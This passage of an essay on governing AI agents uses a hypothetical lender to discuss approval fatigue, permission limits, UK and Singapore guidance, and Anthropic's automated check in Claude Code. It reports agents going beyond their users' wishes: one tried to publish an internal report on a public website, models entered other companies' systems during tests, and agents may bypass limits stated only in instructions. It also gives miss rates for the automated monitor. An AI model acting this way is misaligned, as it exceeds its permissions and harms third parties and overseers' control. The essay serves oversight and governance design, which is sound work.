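Software can enforce some of these rules. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of how organisations might build such controls into running systems. Some designs automatically block a new version that fails a safety threshold. But many studies proposed architectures or prototypes, few tested them in realistic conditions, and the controls rarely connected a warning to a person who had to act on it. The lender should therefore send each warning directly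 to the person who can stop the refusals.

Suspending the system also requires a fallback. In MASAI, scans that the AI could not process went through the standard procedure. For the lender, reading all 3,000 files properly at 20 minutes each would take 1,000 hours a month, or about seven full-time employees. It could keep sending automatic offers if the fault affected only refusals, reinstate an older version of the model, or tell applicants that their decisions will be late. It should also have employees decide some applications without the model during normal months, so that they still know how to do it when the system stops.

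## What becomes of final authority when AI agents act faster than people can check?

A scoring model produces a number, and nothing happens to the applicant until the lender uses it. An AI agent carries out many steps towards a goal, using tools such as email, databases and web browsers. (The alleged agent in Mobley was a company.) *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, describes the change agents bring as a move from using tools to delegating outcomes. For now, businesses mostly give agents narrow tasks such as handling refunds, and often have them pass cases to staff.

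Suppose the example lender has 200 applications on hold for missing documents, and it tells an agent to clear them. For each one, the agent searches the lender's mailbox for the documents, updates the file, and either sends it for scoring or closes it. That one instruction leads to 600 actions, which the agent might finish in ten minutes.

The agent closes 40 applications. One belongs to a woman whose payslips it missed because she sent them from her husband's email address. Closing her file harms her about as much as refusing her would, although nobody at the lender decided to refuse her and the model never scored her. In the lender's records, this mistaken closure looks the same as the other 39.

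An agent's early mistakes can also spread to later steps. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives the example of an agent that invents an inventory figure, which leads later steps to order far too much or too little. Kasneci and Kasneci call this action amplification. A user may notice the wrong answer when a chatbot misreads a request, but an agent that misreads the same request may already have changed the data.

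### Six hundred approvals

The obvious way to keep a person in charge is to make the agent ask before each step. At 20 seconds a request, approving the lender's 600 actions would take

600 × 20 = 12,000 seconds,

or three hours and 20 minutes, to supervise ten minutes of the agent's work. An employee would spend a third of that time approving mailbox searches.

The best figures on how people handle such requests come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its agent Claude Code writes and runs software, and used to ask by default before running a command or changing a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of these requests. In August 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported 97%.

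Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. But Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off approval requests or told the software not to ask again about a type of command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off.

In a more direct test, an outside research company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, once in each session, replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

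The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that manual approval works badly, since it was about to introduce a replacement. Still, the decline over a session is what one would expect from research on people who search for rare targets.

These rates matter because even a very reliable agent makes mistakes over a long job. Suppose each of the 600 actions has a one in 1,000 chance of being harmful, independently of the others. The chance of at least one harmful action is

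1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 45%.

If the employee catches 5% of harmful actions, the chance that at least one gets through is still about 43%. The lender would pay for more than three hours of her time to reduce that risk by less than two percentage points.

### What a person can still decide

People seem to pay more attention when they have something substantial to judge. Claude Code sometimes presents a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests to take a single step. The higher rate suggests that people read the plans, but it doesn't measure how many bad plans they catch, because some rejections probably reflect taste.

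For the lender, a useful plan would show that the agent intends to close every application whose documents it cannot find in the main mailbox. An employee who knows that applicants often write from a relative's address could object and prevent the mistake. She would be unlikely to spot it later from 40 identical requests to close a file.

Final authority over an agent therefore depends largely on what people decide before it starts. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions allow it to do) from its autonomy (how far it can choose its own way of reaching the goal). The lender can let the agent choose the order in which it handles the files without giving it any means of paying out a loan.

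| Agent's action | The lender's rule | If it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search the mailbox | Allowed | There is nothing to undo, unless the agent passes on what it read |
| Mark a document as received | Allowed, and the software keeps the old entry | An employee restores the entry |
| Email an applicant | Allowed, up to 50 an hour | The lender can only send a correction |
| Close an application | An employee approves it | The lender reopens the file, which may be too late |
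| Pay out a loan | The agent's account cannot do this | Does not arise |

If the lender puts these limits only in the agent's instructions, for example by writing "never pay out a loan", the agent may not follow them. In a case study on an open-source agent called OpenClaw, IMDA warns that agents can bypass or "forget" limits of this kind, and recommends enforcing human approval through the surrounding system where possible. Kasneci and Kasneci likewise want the model only to propose actions, while separate software decides which to authorise.

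Reserving a few actions for approval gives the reviewer time to think. Spending three minutes on each of the 40 closures would take the employee two hours, less than she would need to approve all 600 actions with little scrutiny. In its January text, IMDA asked for human approval at significant points, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and for regular audits of whether the approval still works.

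A list of reserved actions can miss harm that builds up from small steps. An agent that needs approval only for payments above 1,000 can make ten payments of 900 without asking anybody. The lender should therefore also limit totals, such as the amount an agent can pay in a day.

### Stopping and undoing

A person who watches an agent without approving each step can still stop it. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, an earlier Anthropic study found that experienced users approved fewer actions but interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have moved from approving each step (human in the loop) to monitoring the agent and intervening (human on the loop).

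That works only if the person can act before the harm is done. The lender's agent takes one action a second, so if an employee needs two minutes to notice a problem and press the stop button, the agent will take another 120 actions first. Some stops therefore have to be automatic. Claude Code, for example, returns to manual approval after its automated check has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The lender could have its agent pause automatically after proposing 20 closures, because an unusually high number might mean the mailbox search has failed.

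Someone may have to undo whatever the agent did before it stopped. *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* includes a case study of Dayos, a software company that sorted its internal IT requests by how much harm a mistake would do, whether the action was reversible, and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, on its own. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

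A reviewer at Dayos checks a sample of the automatic cases every two weeks, on the reasoning that staff can correct any errors without lasting damage. That may be too optimistic, because these cases include requests for access. If the agent lets the wrong employee into the payroll files, Dayos can withdraw the access in seconds, but the employee may already have seen everyone's salary. The case study gives no error rate, so it is better evidence that a company can work this way than that doing so is safe.

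The woman whose application the lender closed has a similar problem. An employee can reopen her file with one click, but if that takes a fortnight to happen, she may already have lost the flat she wanted to rent with the loan. When the lender judges whether an action is reversible, it should consider whether the effects on the applicant can be undone, as well as whether the file can be reopened.

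### Singapore and the UK on who answers

Singapore's digital ministry launched the first version of the framework in Davos on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA replaced it in May with a longer version that draws on comments from more than 60 companies. The UK competition authority published its own guidance in March.

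The British guidance is clearer about who is responsible to the customer. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) states that businesses are as responsible for what an AI agent does as for what their staff do, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that doesn't check whether its supplier has trained the agent properly may itself break the law. The guidance is based on binding consumer law, and the maximum fine is 10% of worldwide turnover.

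The comparison with employees has a limit. In 2020, the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not vicariously liable for an employee who leaked his colleagues' payroll data because of a personal grudge. A company should not escape liability by arguing that its agent, too, was pursuing its own ends, because the Morrisons employee had a life and motives outside his job, while an agent works only on the tasks and with the access that someone has given it. CMA makes no exception for agents that behave unexpectedly.

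Singapore's framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out. The framework covers any organisation that deploys agents, whether or not consumers are involved. IMDA's main concern is that responsibility gets lost when several companies and departments each handle part of an agent's work, so it asks organisations to divide responsibilities clearly, both internally and with their suppliers.

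The two approaches are compatible. If a refund agent wrongly turns a customer away, she needs to know only that the shop is responsible, which the British guidance makes clear. The shop needs to know who should have noticed that the agent was ignoring the shop's extended returns policy, and IMDA's framework is more useful for that. The danger in dividing responsibilities is that the shop might use the division as an excuse to the customer.

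The texts differ more in wording than in substance on human oversight. CMA asks for "a human in the loop" who actively checks that the agent is making correct decisions. But in its examples, someone with suitable experience regularly reviews the agent's exchanges with customers and corrects the agent if there is a problem. By then, a refund has usually been granted or refused, so the reviewer is on or over the loop rather than in it. IMDA says openly that continuous oversight of everything agents do becomes impractical at scale.

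IMDA also expects employees who use agents to take some responsibility, once their employer has told them what the agent can do and trained them to supervise it. This is reasonable for someone who chooses the agent's task and can stop it, but an employee who has to approve 600 actions in an afternoon could easily become another moral crumple zone.

### The incidents of 2026

Several developers have had to explain why their agents entered other organisations' systems. In October 2026, OpenAI acknowledged at an Australian parliamentary hearing that it had responded inadequately after an agent accessed a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Meta said its model entered another company's systems because of a testing partner's misconfiguration. Google's model entered the systems of three companies during a test by the same partner.

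OpenAI admitted that it should have responded better. That admission concerns accountability and does not settle whether OpenAI was at fault for the access itself or owes anyone compensation. But in making it, OpenAI accepted that responding was its job, so it would be hard for the company to claim later that the agent's conduct was not its concern.

Meta attributes the mistake to its partner, and it may well be right. The Google incident makes this somewhat more plausible, because two developers' models got into real companies during work with the same partner. If the partner set up the test wrongly, it probably deserves much of the blame, and Meta may be able to recover some of its costs under their contract.

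Even so, a misconfigured test better explains how a model could reach a real company than why nothing stopped it from going in. Meta and Google could each have asked their partner to prove that the test was sealed off, or set limits on the model that did not depend on the partner's settings. Both developers should rely less on one contractor's settings when the ability being tested is more dangerous.

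The company that suffered the intrusion is in much the same position as the refused loan applicant. It has no contract with the testing partner and may never have heard of it. For that company, it makes sense to treat the intrusion as the act of Meta's model in a test done for Meta, and to let Meta and its partner settle the cost between them. AB 316 would produce a similar result in a California lawsuit, since a developer could not blame the model's autonomy but could offer evidence of the partner's fault.

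The British guidance concerns how businesses treat consumers, so it does not directly cover these incidents. Its principle that a business must check what its suppliers have done would still be sensible to apply to a testing partner.

### Should software approve the software?

In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default setting in Claude Code so that most individual and team users are no longer asked to approve each step. In the new default, which Anthropic calls auto mode, a second AI system checks the agent's actions and blocks those that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. For example, when one of Anthropic's own agents failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public website, and the check blocked the attempt.

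The case for this change is strong if the alternative is the approval people actually give. The automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment. The human testers had refused only six of the 116 it let through, so having a tester review everything the check allowed would have raised the total stopped from 937 to 943. In the lender's example, a check that caught 89% of harmful actions would cut the chance of at least one getting through from 45% to about 6%.

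Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for different work. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm.

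The check does worse on a harder test. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and an earlier version of the check missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks the agent to tidy up some proposed changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history, and she is usually the best judge of what she meant.

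Someone also has to decide how cautious the check should be. The first stage of that earlier version, used alone, missed 6.6% of the real cases and blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding a second stage reduced the wrongly blocked actions to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. In a job of 600 harmless actions, the second stage would cut interruptions from about 51 to two or three. Anthropic accepted more missed dangers in return for far fewer interruptions, which may be the right choice for writing software. But somebody should have to defend that choice, because it is the same kind of choice as the lender's cut-off of 600.

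If the lender uses such a check, the person in charge should be someone at the lender who can change its settings or switch it off. Organisations that use Claude Code, for example, can add actions that its check must always block, and can turn auto mode off. The person in charge should also test the check by planting harmful actions and counting how many it catches. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend recording the evidence behind every action and the rule that authorised it. With that record, the lender could tell the woman with the missing payslips which rule authorised closing her file, and then change the rule.

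Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves rather than rely on the check. Its figures are also about software development, although it announced in October that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps. A check that flags a command to delete a database may still allow an agent to change a loan application from "open" to "closed". That change is tiny, stays inside the lender's own system and is easy to reverse, so it meets few of the criteria for a dangerous command. Even an accurate automated check would not satisfy a law that requires a person to make the decision. The lender could reasonably let software approve the agent's searches and updates, but an employee should still decide whether to close the application.
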